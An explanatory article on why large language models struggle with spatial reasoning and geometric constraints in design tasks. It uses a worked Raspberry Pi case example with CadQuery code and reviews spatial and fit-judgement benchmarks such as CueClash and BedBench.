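# Why large language models struggle with spatial reasoning and geometric constraints in design

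## What does a design task ask of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly. People now also ask these models to design things such as brackets, floor plans, circuit board layouts and 3D-printed parts. A design has to satisfy geometric constraints, which are requirements on the size, shape and position of its parts. Meeting them takes spatial reasoning, the ability to work out where things are, how large they are, and how both change when something moves or grows. Users often find that a model explains the relevant rules well and then produces an object that breaks them.

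### Shapes as strings of tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and short runs of digits. The model converts the tokens into lists of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore produces a design one token at a time. It can write a correction later, but it cannot go back and change a dimension it has already written.

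Tokenizers also split numbers, and they do so in different ways. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) contrasts models such as Llama 3, which treat 347 as one token, with models such as Qwen 2, which split it into 3, 4 and 7. To write the sum of 347 and 231, Llama 3 has to generate all three digits of 578 in one step, while Qwen 2 can generate them one at a time, with the earlier digits already written. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of up to three digits and group the digits from the left. A length of 1250 mm then becomes 125 followed by 0, and the token 125 represents a value ten times as large as it does in "125 mm".

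A language model receives shapes as words, lists or code. Words like "behind" and "on top of" describe relative position but give no measurements. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, call such descriptions qualitative and contrast them with quantitative ones, which are continuous and precise. A list of corner points does give measurements. For example, the outline of a rectangle might be written as (0, 0), (90, 0), (90, 61), (0, 61). But corners that are next to each other in the shape can be far apart in the list. Here the first and last points share an edge but are the furthest apart in the text.

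Code can record how an object is built as well as its outline. Engineers build solid models with computer-aided design (CAD) software, and a CAD program is code that builds such a model from operations and numbers that a person can edit. Many researchers write these programs with CadQuery, a Python library. An example in CadQuery's *Introduction* makes a flat plate with a hole in three lines, two of which only name dimensions. Such programs use parametric modelling. As Baumeister, Bönsch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning-based 3D CAD model generation in mechanical engineering*, the model stores relations between its elements along with their sizes, so that a change in one part carries over to the others.

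### A case for a circuit board

One example of a design task is a 3D-printed case for the Raspberry Pi 5, a computer on a single circuit board. The manufacturer's drawing (Raspberry Pi, 2025) shows that the board measures 85 by 56 mm and that its four mounting holes form a rectangle of 58 by 49 mm.

The designer first has to recall some rules. The online manufacturing service Hubs, in *How do you design enclosures for 3D printing?*, recommends walls at least 2 mm thick, 0.5 mm of clearance (the space that must remain between two parts) around every internal component, 1 mm of clearance on each side of a port, and 0.25 mm of extra diameter for screw holes. The electronics website All About Circuits gives nearly the same figures for a Raspberry Pi 5 case.

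Parts need clearance because no workshop hits a dimension exactly. Tolerance is the permitted deviation of a dimension from its stated value. McGill University gives the example of a slot 0.498 to 0.502 inches wide, a tolerance of 0.004, and a mating part 0.495 to 0.497 inches wide, a tolerance of 0.002. Even the largest part leaves 0.001 inches of space in the smallest slot, so the two always fit together. Hubs puts the accuracy of good printing processes at 0.2 to 0.5 mm, so a case cavity meant to be 86 mm long might come out at 85.5 mm, which leaves a quarter of a millimetre at each end of an 85 mm board.

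Recalling the rules does not settle the dimensions, partly because the rules disagree and someone has to choose between them. For the joint between lid and base, the University of Zurich's *Design Guideline FDM* recommends 0.5 mm between connecting parts. *Design the clearance and tolerance*, a workshop guide from the University of the Arts London's Creative Computing Institute, suggests 0.15 to 0.2 mm for parts that people take apart by hand, and notes that material, print orientation and shape all affect the fit. The cavity also needs clearance on both sides of the board, so its length is 85 + 2 × 0.5 = 86 mm and its width 57 mm. With 2 mm walls, the outside measures 90 by 61 mm. Adding the clearance only once would make the cavity 85.5 mm long, with half the intended clearance.

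The screw posts pose a different problem, because the mounting holes are centred across the width but not along the length. Across the width, the holes sit 3.5 mm from each edge (3.5 + 49 + 3.5 = 56). Along the length, the first pair is 3.5 mm from one end, and the second pair, 58 mm further on, is 23.5 mm from the other end. A designer who centres the pattern, as one would on most rectangular plates, puts every post 10 mm away from its hole, even if all the arithmetic is correct.

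After that the designer must make a fit judgement, which means deciding whether an object can go inside a given space without overlap. For a flat board in a rectangular cavity, this takes two comparisons. But a real board carries sockets, and a socket that projects past the board's edge will catch on a closed wall as the board goes in, so a cavity that fits the board perfectly may still leave no way to insert it.

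The last demand is consistency. A CAD program for the lower half of the case could look like this, with all lengths in millimetres:

```python
import cadquery as cq

board_l, board_w = 85, 56     # the circuit board
gap, wall = 0.5, 2            # clearance per side, wall thickness
height = 25

outer_l = board_l + 2 * (gap + wall)
outer_w = board_w + 2 * (gap + wall)
first = wall + gap + 3.5      # first post, from the outer corner

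tray = (cq.Workplane("XY")
        .box(outer_l, outer_w, height, centered=False)
        .faces(">Z").shell(-wall))
posts = (cq.Workplane("XY")
         .pushPoints([(first + x, first + y)
                      for x in (0, 58) for y in (0, 49)])
         .circle(3).extrude(wall + 3))
tray = tray.union(posts)
```

If the user now wants 3 mm walls, this program needs only one edit. The outside grows to 92 by 63 mm, the first post moves from 6 to 7 mm from the outer corner, and the cavity stays at 86 by 57 mm. If the outer dimensions had been hard-coded as 90 and 61, the thicker walls would have grown inward and left a cavity of 84 by 55 mm, too small for the 85 by 56 mm board. Both versions run without an error message. According to *ASSEMCAD* (2026), plain CadQuery places the parts of an assembly by location alone and has no layer that checks whether they belong together.

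Engineers use the term design intent for how a CAD model should behave when someone modifies it. CadQuery's developers give the example of a block with screw holes at the corners and a round pocket in the middle. Most people assume, without being told, that the pocket stays in the middle when the block changes size. Whether it does depends on how the program specifies the pocket's position.

### Knowing the rule and applying it

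The case draws on two abilities that are easy to confuse, verbal knowledge and spatial reasoning. Verbal knowledge is enough to state that a board needs 0.5 mm of clearance on each side, and a model can learn that from any of the guides above. Spatial reasoning is needed to apply the rule to this particular board, which requires an 86 mm cavity and off-centre posts. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, makes a similar distinction in its error categories. One covers errors caused by missing engineering knowledge, and another covers violations of constraints stated explicitly in the brief. A further category covers textbook solutions that a model recalls without adapting them, and the centred screw posts seem to fit it.

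Constraints can also be explicit or implicit. An explicit constraint is stated in a form that can be checked, such as "no wider than 65 mm". An implicit constraint is one that the design must meet although the brief does not state it. *ExpConCAD* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a flat plate with two circular through holes". This request contains no numbers, but the paper lists three conditions that the design must meet: the centre of each hole lies within the plate, the distance between the centres exceeds the sum of the two radii, and each cut is deeper than the plate's thickness. This list is slightly too lenient. A hole of 3 mm radius with its centre 1 mm inside the edge can meet all three conditions and still break through the edge, so the centre must lie more than one radius from every edge.

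The circuit-board case has implicit constraints that don't come from geometry. Raspberry Pi asks users to run the board in a well-ventilated place and not to cover any case around it, so a sealed box could meet every dimension and still be a bad case. The company also warns that the drawing omits some components and that its dimensions are approximate, so the 25 mm height in the program above is a guess until somebody measures the tallest part.

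Software can check a constraint only after somebody has put it into the specification. Yang and Wang (2026) point out in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* that when a program decides where material should go in a mechanical part, fixed rules can catch a support with nothing attached to it but cannot determine whether a washer that nobody mentioned should stay solid.

### Text, code or image, with tools or without

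A model can receive the same design in several forms, some harder to work with than others. Text copied from Raspberry Pi's drawing runs the dimensions 56, 47 and 29.1 together as "564729.1" and gives two diameters, 3 and 2.7, without linking either to a hole. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can receive the drawing as a picture that preserves the positions, but it then has to read small print and follow thin lines. Liu, Xue and colleagues add that the image component of such models divides a picture into patches, and that developers tune it mainly to match pictures with words, with less regard for three-dimensional shape.

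Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which researchers compare models, differ in the same way. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) includes a text task that lists 86 named parameters for a single plate, and drawing tasks that supply no geometry beyond the drawing. The plate task mostly requires the model to build the part accurately from given numbers, whereas the drawing tasks first require it to find the numbers, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the form of the input.

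A score also means little without the conditions the model worked under. A model works unaided when it answers without running code, measuring, rendering a picture or using any other tool. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. A model in reasoning mode can still be unaided, because writing out steps is not using a tool. An agent is a model that acts in steps, running tools and seeing their results before it continues. The harness is the software that provides the tools and feeds back the results. Chen and colleagues stress that an agent's score measures the model and harness together.

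Circuit-board routing, the drawing of copper tracks between components, shows how much these conditions differ. In one setting of *PCBWorld* (2026), the model receives the initial board and writes every track and every connection between layers into the text of the board file. It never sees the partly routed board. An agent doing the same task could lay one track, get a report of a short circuit and move the track.

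### Four candidate explanations

Suppose a model returns a case whose cavity is the wrong length, 85.5 mm. The model may have made an arithmetic error, failed to grasp that the board has two ends, or assumed that 0.25 mm was a reasonable clearance because the brief gave none. Any of these could produce the same wrong number, so a single failure cannot show why models struggle. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may be correct.

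The simplest explanation for language models' trouble with design tasks is weak arithmetic. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) argue that models can manage long calculations only with external tools or long chains of written reasoning, partly because tokenizers split numbers. If arithmetic were the only problem, a calculator would fix it, and errors would increase with the length of the calculation regardless of the object's shape.

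A deeper deficit would be the lack of any internal spatial representation that works like a map. Liu, Xue and colleagues argue that models have this deficit, and that they learn that "left of" tends to appear between the names of two objects without understanding the relation geometrically. Such a model could do all the arithmetic correctly and still centre the screw posts. Researchers can test this claim by training a probe, a small model that reads a quantity such as a position from another model's internal activations.

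Design also involves revising earlier choices. A human designer shifts a socket, notices that it now blocks a screw, and shifts it back. A model that writes a layout in one pass fixes the position of the first socket before it has placed the last. It doesn't try other arrangements unless it does so in its written reasoning or the surrounding software lets it try again. The typical failure would be a layout in which each part has a sensible place on its own but two of them collide. A program that rejects bad arrangements should help such a model a good deal, even if its arithmetic and spatial reasoning don't improve.

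The remaining explanation is that the brief leaves out information the model needs. *CADDesigner* (2025) notes that designers at an early stage usually have only a rough description or a sketch and find it hard to define exact parameters. For example, "Make me a case for my Raspberry Pi" leaves out the clearance, the printer, the ventilation and which ports must stay open. A human engineer would ask for these details, or fill them in from experience and say so. If missing information is the main cause, adding these details to the brief should improve the result without any change to the model.

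## How wide is the gap between describing space and computing with it?

All four explanations start from the observation that models describe space better than they compute with it. General tests of spatial reasoning, most of them unrelated to design, give an idea of how large the gap is. These tests vary in the form of the input, as the design benchmarks do, and also in the kind of answer they require. Qualitative questions are about a relation, such as whether the key is inside the drawer, and metric questions are about a distance, angle, area or volume. Unless stated otherwise, the models below worked unaided.

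### Relations and measurements

Even small models now do well on qualitative questions about photographs. CV-Bench is a widely used set of such questions, many of them about which of two objects is closer. *SpatialMem* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered 97.2% of the indoor questions correctly, both for depth (distance from the camera) and for distance between objects. Outdoors it got 92.0% for depth but only 76.8% for distance. Models trained specially for spatial tasks scored only one to three points higher.

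Scores drop when the answer has to be a number. Within one benchmark, *From Sight to Foresight* (2026) found that general vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL tended to be more accurate on directions and relations than on distance, displacement and speed. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B estimated distances between objects from video frames of rooms and scored 0.46 on mean relative accuracy. This metric is the share of ten error limits, from 50% down to 5%, that an estimate stays within. A model whose estimates were all about 30% off would score roughly the same. An error of 30% on the 86 mm cavity of the circuit-board case would be 26 mm.

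The same model reached 0.94 when it could call measuring tools that were given the true position and size of every object. The tools did the calculation, so this score doesn't show whether the model could have done it. When the tools relied on existing detection software, all but one version did worse than the model alone, which shows that getting the measurements was the hard part.

Models can also fail when the text gives them exact numbers. In *From Symbolic to Geometric* (2026), models received shapes as lists of coordinates and had to estimate areas, lengths and distances. The open models failed on most tasks, especially on areas and distances. A DeepSeek reasoning model was more accurate because it did the mathematics step by step, but it could take several minutes on a simple question and often returned no valid answer.

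### Tests in text alone

A text-only test removes vision as a factor. In *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) tested whether models build something like a mental map from a description or only repeat words that often occur together. They had people describe photographs of bedrooms, kitchens, classrooms and other rooms, then wrote 485 questions about the descriptions, ranging from simple retrieval to what would change if somebody moved an object. The models never saw the photographs. For a second part, a program generated two- and three-dimensional scenes with complete or incomplete information, and about 400 questions for each of the four combinations. In the incomplete scenes, some relations cannot be worked out, and the model has to identify these cases.

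Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2, which Jiang and colleagues included as a large reference model, answered 80.6% of the questions about rooms correctly. Mistral-7B, the oldest model, answered 32.0% correctly, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. There is no human score for comparison.

Models did worst on descriptions from an observer's point of view. On simple questions about position, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 89% right when the description used fixed directions such as north and south, and 43% when it used left and right from somebody's viewpoint, though the second figure comes from only 28 questions. In a typical mistake, a person is lying on their back with their head to the north, so their left hand points east, but models tended to answer west, as if the person were standing facing north.

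Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models rely on word associations and lack a coherent map of the scene. Their results support this for small models but provide little evidence about the best ones. They also argue that complete information makes models perform worse, because the models lose track of the many relations. But Qwen3-8B, the strongest model in that part of the test, did better with complete information, scoring 85.5% on complete two-dimensional scenes and 80.0% on incomplete ones, with a similar difference in three dimensions.

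Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* suggests that strong models can handle changes of viewpoint. Each of its 330 problems describes a square board with a few particles on it, followed by 10 to 200 actions that move or turn the board or a particle. The model must then state a position or direction, in absolute or relative terms. In a shortened example, a particle facing south moves one step backward, still facing south. The board then turns 180 degrees with everything on it, so the particle ends up facing north.

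GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the SnorkelSpatial problems, followed by Grok 4 Fast Reasoning with 84.85% and GPT-5 with 73.94%. Of the 33 models tested, 19 scored between 12 and 15%, including a model as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Snorkel AI counts a problem as failed if a model returns no valid output in ten attempts, so formatting errors may explain part of these low scores. The company has since archived the test. SnorkelSpatial supplies every position and rule, and every movement is a single step or quarter turn, so the arithmetic is trivial and the hard part is keeping track of the changes over a long sequence.

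Code that draws shapes is closer to design, since a model that writes CAD programs has to predict what shape its code will produce. *GeoGramBench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 geometry problems in which code replaces the figure and the answer is a number. At the easiest of its three levels, the code draws one or two simple shapes. The middle level combines several, and the hardest involves solids, folding, rotation or projection.

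Luo and colleagues tested 19 models and averaged each model's scores over eight answers per problem. GPT-5 scored 90% at the lowest level, 85% at the middle level and 39% at the highest. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best score at the highest level, 49%. At that level, GPT-5 still answered 81% of the length questions correctly, but only 22% of the volume questions and 19% of the area questions. It could evidently read the code but struggled to assemble the parts into a solid.

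A check on an older set of mathematics problems gave a similar result. QwQ-32B's accuracy on problems with drawing code fell as the figure became more complex, but hardly depended on how much reasoning the problem required. GeoGramBench has no human score, and these results are from 2025, so they are best read as a lower bound on how well models of late 2026 perform.

### Tests on pictures

The gap between models and people is widest on photographs of real structures. *Thinking in Structures* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SSI-Bench, a set of 1,000 questions about pictures of roofs, stairs, bridges, towers and similar structures. Each question highlights three or four beams, groups of beams or groups of joints and asks the model to rank them by length, height above the ground, enclosed volume or the number of steps needed to get from one beam to another along the structure. An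 answer counts only if the whole order is right.

Six people with basic knowledge of structures averaged 91.6%. Among 31 models from the generation available at the start of 2026, Gemini 3 Flash did best with 33.6%. GPT-5.2 scored 29.1%, and the best open model scored 22.2%. Random guessing gives 12.85%.

Some of this gap comes from the all-or-nothing scoring rule. A model that judged each neighbouring pair in a group of four correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole order right only about half the time. Yang and colleagues also shrank the pictures to at most 512 pixels on the longer side, which probably made thin beams harder to judge. But people did well under the same scoring rule, and many of the models' mistakes were geometric. In a sample of 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro mistook the visible part of a half-hidden beam for the whole beam, compared flat areas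 in the picture when the question was about volume, and confused near with far. Raising its thinking level from low to high only improved its score from 27.1% to 29.5%.

Newer models still struggle with pictures when a question combines several steps. *SpatialCLI* (July 2026) includes 516 six-option questions that require the model to locate objects, outline them, and judge their depth and orientation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.9%, though Gemini's score may be inflated because it also wrote the questions.

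A model has caught up with people on one test of drawing floor plans from photographs. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, an agent draws a floor plan of an apartment from about 20 photographs. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and keeps a notepad, so it can use what it learned from one apartment in the next. Scores run from 0 for a random plan to 1 for a perfect one. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 0.586, the same as the human score, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 0.544 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.512. GPT-5.5, one of the leaders in May, scored 0.362. The human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments, so the tie is approximate.

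The score also has little to do with measurement. Half of it is the number of room connections that appear in both plans, divided by the number that appear in either. If an apartment has five connections and the agent draws five, of which four are correct, this half is 4/6, or 0.67. Most of the rest depends on the number of rooms and doors and on how many doors each room has. The agent has to draw relative sizes, but the score doesn't check them. A mirrored plan scores as well as the correct one, although a mirrored set of screw posts would be useless. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in its summary *Blueprint-Bench 2* that the scoring doesn't compare how far the two drawings overlap either. The tie with people therefore concerns which rooms connect, a mostly qualitative question.

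The two picture tests also rank models differently. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on SSI-Bench, did no better than a random plan on Blueprint-Bench 2.

### The step from picture to layout

These tests differ in so many ways that comparing their scores can't show whether the picture or the geometry causes the trouble. *CueClash* (Dan, November 2026) tests the same models on the same scenes in several forms. The scenes are computer-generated pictures of four to eight simple solids on flat ground. For each item, the model judges whether a statement is true, such as that one object is taller than another, that two objects touch, or that one would fit through the gap between two others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 600 items of medium difficulty, with the models set to low reasoning effort. Guessing gives 50%.

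| What the model received | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| Picture | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| Picture and each object's distance from the camera | 89 | 89 | 84 |
| Picture and a map of the scene from above | 93 | 93 | 92 |
| Coordinates on the ground, no picture | 96 | 92 | 93 |
| Coordinates and an exact definition of each relation | 99 | 100 | 99.5 |

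All three models could apply the relations almost perfectly once they had the layout and knew what the words meant. Most of their errors came from extracting the layout from the picture. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 a zoom tool and a Python interpreter for the image helped only modestly. The last step in the table, from 92–96% to nearly 100%, comes largely from the wording. Dan counts an object as "between" two others only if it lies within 10 degrees of the line joining them, as seen from either end, and the models read the word more loosely. Someone writing a design brief could run into the same problem.

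This result doesn't hold for five weaker models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large. They stayed at or below 68% even with coordinates, so they also had trouble with the relations themselves. The result also doesn't show how precisely the strong models calculate, because Dan discarded statements about fit in which the gap and the object differed by less than 20%. That cutoff would exclude the circuit board, which is 85 mm long in an 86 mm cavity, a difference of about 1%.

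### Right answers without geometry

A model can answer a spatial question correctly without using the geometry. It may rely on general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or on patterns in the test's answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that the answer was "2" in more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test on videos of indoor scenes. In CV-Bench's depth questions, books were the closer object 60 times out of 64, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of 42 questions. The position of the correct option can also be predictable. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice test without any images because it always chose the third option.

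The usual control is a blind test, in which the model gets the question but no picture. This shows what the model can already guess, but it misses patterns the model could learn from similar questions. Brown and colleagues therefore trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until it had been tested on every question. Training without pictures raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench.

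They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to guess from such patterns. The score of a video model they had trained on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video, but only from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that on one of VSI-Bench's size tasks, two ordinary models that simply used the benchmark's average sizes scored 0.61 and 0.57, while VLM-3R, which was specially trained for such questions, scored 0.49.

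Patterns in the text can't fully explain a score of 97% on the indoor part of CV-Bench, but models can also use shortcuts in the pictures. The object with the taller outline in a photograph is usually the taller object, so a model can do well by comparing outlines. Dan built CueClash so that the shortcut for each relation gives the right answer exactly half the time. In one scene, a cube spans 132 pixels and the gap behind it only 60, because the cube is much nearer the camera. The gap is actually 1.85 units wide and the cube 1.12, so the cube would fit, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't.

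On items of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 got 96% right when the shortcut worked and 61% when it misled. Some of the misleading items are also harder for other reasons, such as hidden contact points, but a clear difference remained for the statements about fit after Dan adjusted for difficulty. The models had the same weakness on real photographs. In CV-Bench, where the lower of two objects in the frame is usually the closer one, they were 10 to 22 points less accurate on the exceptions.

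Code can also reveal answers. If a program draws a circle with a radius of 5 and the question asks for the radius, the model only has to copy a number. Luo and colleagues rescaled the coordinates in such problems and changed or hid any parameters from which a model could have computed the answer directly.

SSI-Bench includes only groups whose order a model can't reliably read off the flat picture. On the volume questions, eight of the 21 open models score 16.49%, almost exactly chance. This hints at guessing, because identical scores would be a strange coincidence if the models were all comparing volumes, but would be expected if they gave the same order almost every time.

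### Which tests models have solved

By late 2026 models have solved SnorkelSpatial, and the indoor questions in CV-Bench leave almost no room for improvement. The same is true of CueClash when the model gets coordinates and definitions. SSI-Bench and the SpatialCLI questions remain far from solved, at least for the models tested on them. On Blueprint-Bench 2, the best agent matches people, but both are a long way from a perfect plan. SpatialText and GeoGramBench are harder to judge, since their published results don't include the frontier models of 2026.

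The solved tests don't require the model to measure. SnorkelSpatial and the coordinate version of CueClash state the layout and the rules exactly. In CV-Bench the model only has to choose between a few answers, and a rough impression of the picture is often enough. The best model also handled long chains of steps, since SnorkelSpatial goes up to 200 actions. The unsolved tests require a model to recover sizes and positions from pictures and to get several comparisons right at once.

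A design brief that lists every dimension in text gives the model input similar to that of the solved tests. But most of the tests in this section describe or show a finished arrangement, whereas a designer has to produce one. The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (April 2026) has 22 tasks, some of which require the model to produce an arrangement. The best score by a frontier model was 57.6%. All three model families were most accurate on tasks about spatial rules, less accurate on construction tasks, and least accurate on planning. The most common failure was geometry that looked plausible locally but broke a constraint on the whole.

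## Can a model tell whether one thing fits inside another?

Judging whether one thing fits inside another is one of the smallest design tasks that depend on measurement. The flat circuit board in its rectangular cavity needed only two comparisons. A solid object needs at least three, and it may also have to turn, tilt or squeeze through an opening.

### The test for boxes

The simplest case is a box placed in a box-shaped cavity with its faces parallel to the walls. The box can still make quarter turns, so there are six ways to pair its three side lengths with those of the cavity, but there is no need to try them all. It is enough to sort both sets of lengths from longest to shortest and compare them in that order. The box fits exactly when none of its lengths is greater than the corresponding length of the cavity.

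To see why this works, suppose the box fits in some position. Its two longest sides then lie along two different sides of the cavity, so at least two of the cavity's sides are at least as long as the box's middle side. The cavity's middle side must therefore be at least as long as the box's. The same argument covers the longest and shortest sides.

A box of 120 × 300 × 200 mm seems too big for a cavity of 210 × 125 × 310 mm if one compares the dimensions in the order given, because 300 is more than 125. Sorted from largest to smallest, the box measures 300 × 200 × 120 mm and the cavity 310 × 210 × 125 mm, so the box fits with 10, 10 and 5 mm to spare.

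If the brief requires 3 mm of clearance on every side, each dimension grows by 6 mm, so the box needs 306 × 206 × 126 mm and the fit now fails by 1 mm.

### Volume, length and tilt

Comparing volumes can show that one object won't fit inside another, but not that it will. A bar of 400 × 50 × 50 mm has a volume of 1 litre, and a cube with inner sides of 150 mm holds almost 3.4 litres. The bar still doesn't fit, because the longest straight line inside the cube, between opposite corners, is 150 × √3, or about 260 mm.

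The sorted comparison can also reject objects that fit, because it ignores tilted positions. A thin rod 250 mm long fails the comparison for the same 150 mm cube, and it's too long to lie flat on the bottom, where the diagonal is about 212 mm. But it fits if it runs from a bottom corner to the opposite top corner.

Whether a rod fits along the cube's long diagonal depends on its thickness. In this position, a round rod of length L and diameter d takes up L/√3 + d × √(2/3) in the direction of each edge. For a 250 mm rod, this is 144.3 mm plus about 0.82 times the diameter, and the total may not exceed 150 mm. A rod 6 mm thick therefore fits, but one 8 mm thick doesn't.

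Flat parts behave in the same way. A rectangle with sides p and q, turned by an angle θ, takes up p cos θ + q sin θ in one direction and p sin θ + q cos θ in the other. A strip of 102 × 5 mm is too long to lie straight in a tray of 100 × 60 mm, but it fits at 30 degrees, where it takes up only about 91 × 55 mm. Once tilting is allowed, a few comparisons are no longer enough, and the designer has to search over angles.

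Models can answer some of these questions from common knowledge, as people do. *EmbodiedEval* (2025), a test of models as agents in three-dimensional scenes, includes a question about whether some sofas will fit through a front door. The paper shows GPT-4o picking the right answer, that they will if turned sideways. Its written reasoning mentions comparing the sofas with the door but gives no measurement of either, so it may have drawn on the common knowledge that sofas go through doors sideways.

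### Blocks and containers

The most detailed evidence on fit judgements comes from BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026. A program builds each object from 10 to 15 equal cubes, and the model receives two pictures of it taken from opposite sides. In the container task, the prompt gives a container's dimensions, such as 3 by 2 by 3 blocks, and the model has to decide whether the object would fit inside.

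BedBench has 13 tasks, most of them with 100 questions. Its developers tested 12 open models and four commercial ones: GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 16 date from April 2025 to March 2026. Thirty volunteers answered one question per task. People averaged 70.0% across all tasks, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 51.5%.

The gap varies widely by task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on seven tasks. The best model varies by row, and the last column shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

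| Question | People | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object fit in the container? | 73.3 | 91.6 | 50.0 |
| Is any column more than three blocks high? | 63.3 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
| How many layers does the object have? | 70.0 | 77.0 | 43.0 |
| How many different colours does it have? | 83.3 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| How many blocks does it have? | 76.7 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Which colours are most common? | 76.7 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
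| How many blocks are there of each colour? | 93.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 |

On the container task, the open model Gemma 4 31B did best with 91.6%, followed by Qwen3.5-27B with 88.2% and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash with 88.0% each. The human score is uncertain because it is based on only 30 answers, and its 95% confidence interval is 55.6 to 85.8%. All four models scored above that range. But the volunteers were unpaid and spent about a minute and a half per question, so this compares the models with ordinary people working quickly, not with engineers.

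The models did use the pictures. With reasoning mode off, removing them lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 79.2% to 57.2% and Gemma 4 31B's from 76.0% to 50.0%. Larger models also did better. The smallest Qwen3.5 model scored only 40.0% under the same conditions, worse than guessing. Drawing coordinate axes into the pictures lowered accuracy by about four points on average.

Reasoning mode raised the open models' average on this task from 58.8% to 72.6%, and 11 of the 12 models improved. In its written reasoning on one question, Gemini 3 Flash made the sorted comparison described above, listing the object's dimensions and the container's in order and checking them pair by pair.

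The container task is still an easy version of the problem. The prompt asks about any possible orientation, but the answer key allows only quarter turns, so it would count the tilted 250 mm rod as not fitting. The task requires no clearance, so an object that exactly fills the container counts as fitting. It also ignores how the object would get in.

The margins are also large. Dimensions are whole numbers of blocks, so an object that doesn't fit along a five-block side of the container is too long by at least 20%. By comparison, the box that needed 126 mm in a 125 mm cavity was too big by less than 1%. Like CueClash, the task doesn't cover the small margins that usually decide whether manufactured parts fit.

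### Why counting is harder than comparing

The models that beat the volunteers on the container task almost never counted the blocks of each colour correctly. The best score was Gemma 4 31B's 7.2%, compared with 93.3% for people. Both tasks use the same kind of object and the same two views.

Judging whether an object fits inside a container takes little information. The model needs to find the object's three dimensions, most of which it can read from the outline, and compare them with three numbers already in the prompt. Both steps are easy to write out as text. The model can also get a dimension wrong and still answer correctly. For example, if it thinks a four-block-long object is five blocks long, it will still be right that the object won't fit in a container whose longest side is three blocks.

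When a model has to list colour counts, by contrast, one wrong count makes the whole answer wrong, as one misplaced beam did in SSI-Bench. For the average object, the model has to get between seven and eight counts right, one for each colour.

Strict scoring explains only part of the failure, though. Without reasoning mode, the open models got the count right for about a third of the colours in an object, and they counted too many blocks more than three times as often as too few. They may be counting a block twice when it appears in both pictures, but the developers did not test this. To avoid double counting, a model has to match the blocks in one picture to those in the other, and there is no obvious way to do that in words.

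Reasoning mode helped little here. The open models' average rose from 0.7% to 1.0% for the colour counts and fell from 29.2% to 20.2% for the total number of blocks. The developers read 44 traces of written reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and in 42 of them the model had misread the picture. The models often kept reasoning from the mistake without correcting it.

To test whether counting was the problem, the developers drew the same coloured blocks as separate flat tiles. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, and most of its remaining errors came from calling a gold tile yellow. When the developers treated these two colours as one, it scored 89.8% on the tiles but only 6.0% on the solid objects. The model can count coloured squares, but it has trouble when the squares are faces of a solid seen from two sides. The tiles remove both the hidden faces and the second view, so the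 test can't show which causes more trouble.

### Counts the model has but doesn't use

The developers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, training it further on examples of this one task that used 800 new objects. They changed only the part of the model that handles language, not the part that processes images. The model's score on the colour counts rose from 3.0% to 68.6%.

Training the model to count the blocks of each colour didn't carry over well to identifying the most common colours, even though the counts determine the answer. The fine-tuned model answered correctly only 35.0% of the time from the pictures, but 74.2% of the time when the developers gave it its own counts as text, without pictures. For objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it scored 40.8% from the pictures and 99.4% from the text.

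Models without this training were inconsistent as well. Across the 12 open models without reasoning mode, the answer about the most common colours agreed with the model's own counts for only 21.6% of the objects. In design, a model might similarly read a width correctly from a drawing and then judge the fit without using it. Writing the dimension down first may help, as it did with the colours.

The developers trained a probe to read the colour counts from the data that Qwen3.5-27B's image part passes to its language part. The probe got the complete list right for 65.0% of the objects, compared with 3.0% for the model itself. The counts are mostly recoverable from what the language part receives, so the difficulty seems to lie in using them.

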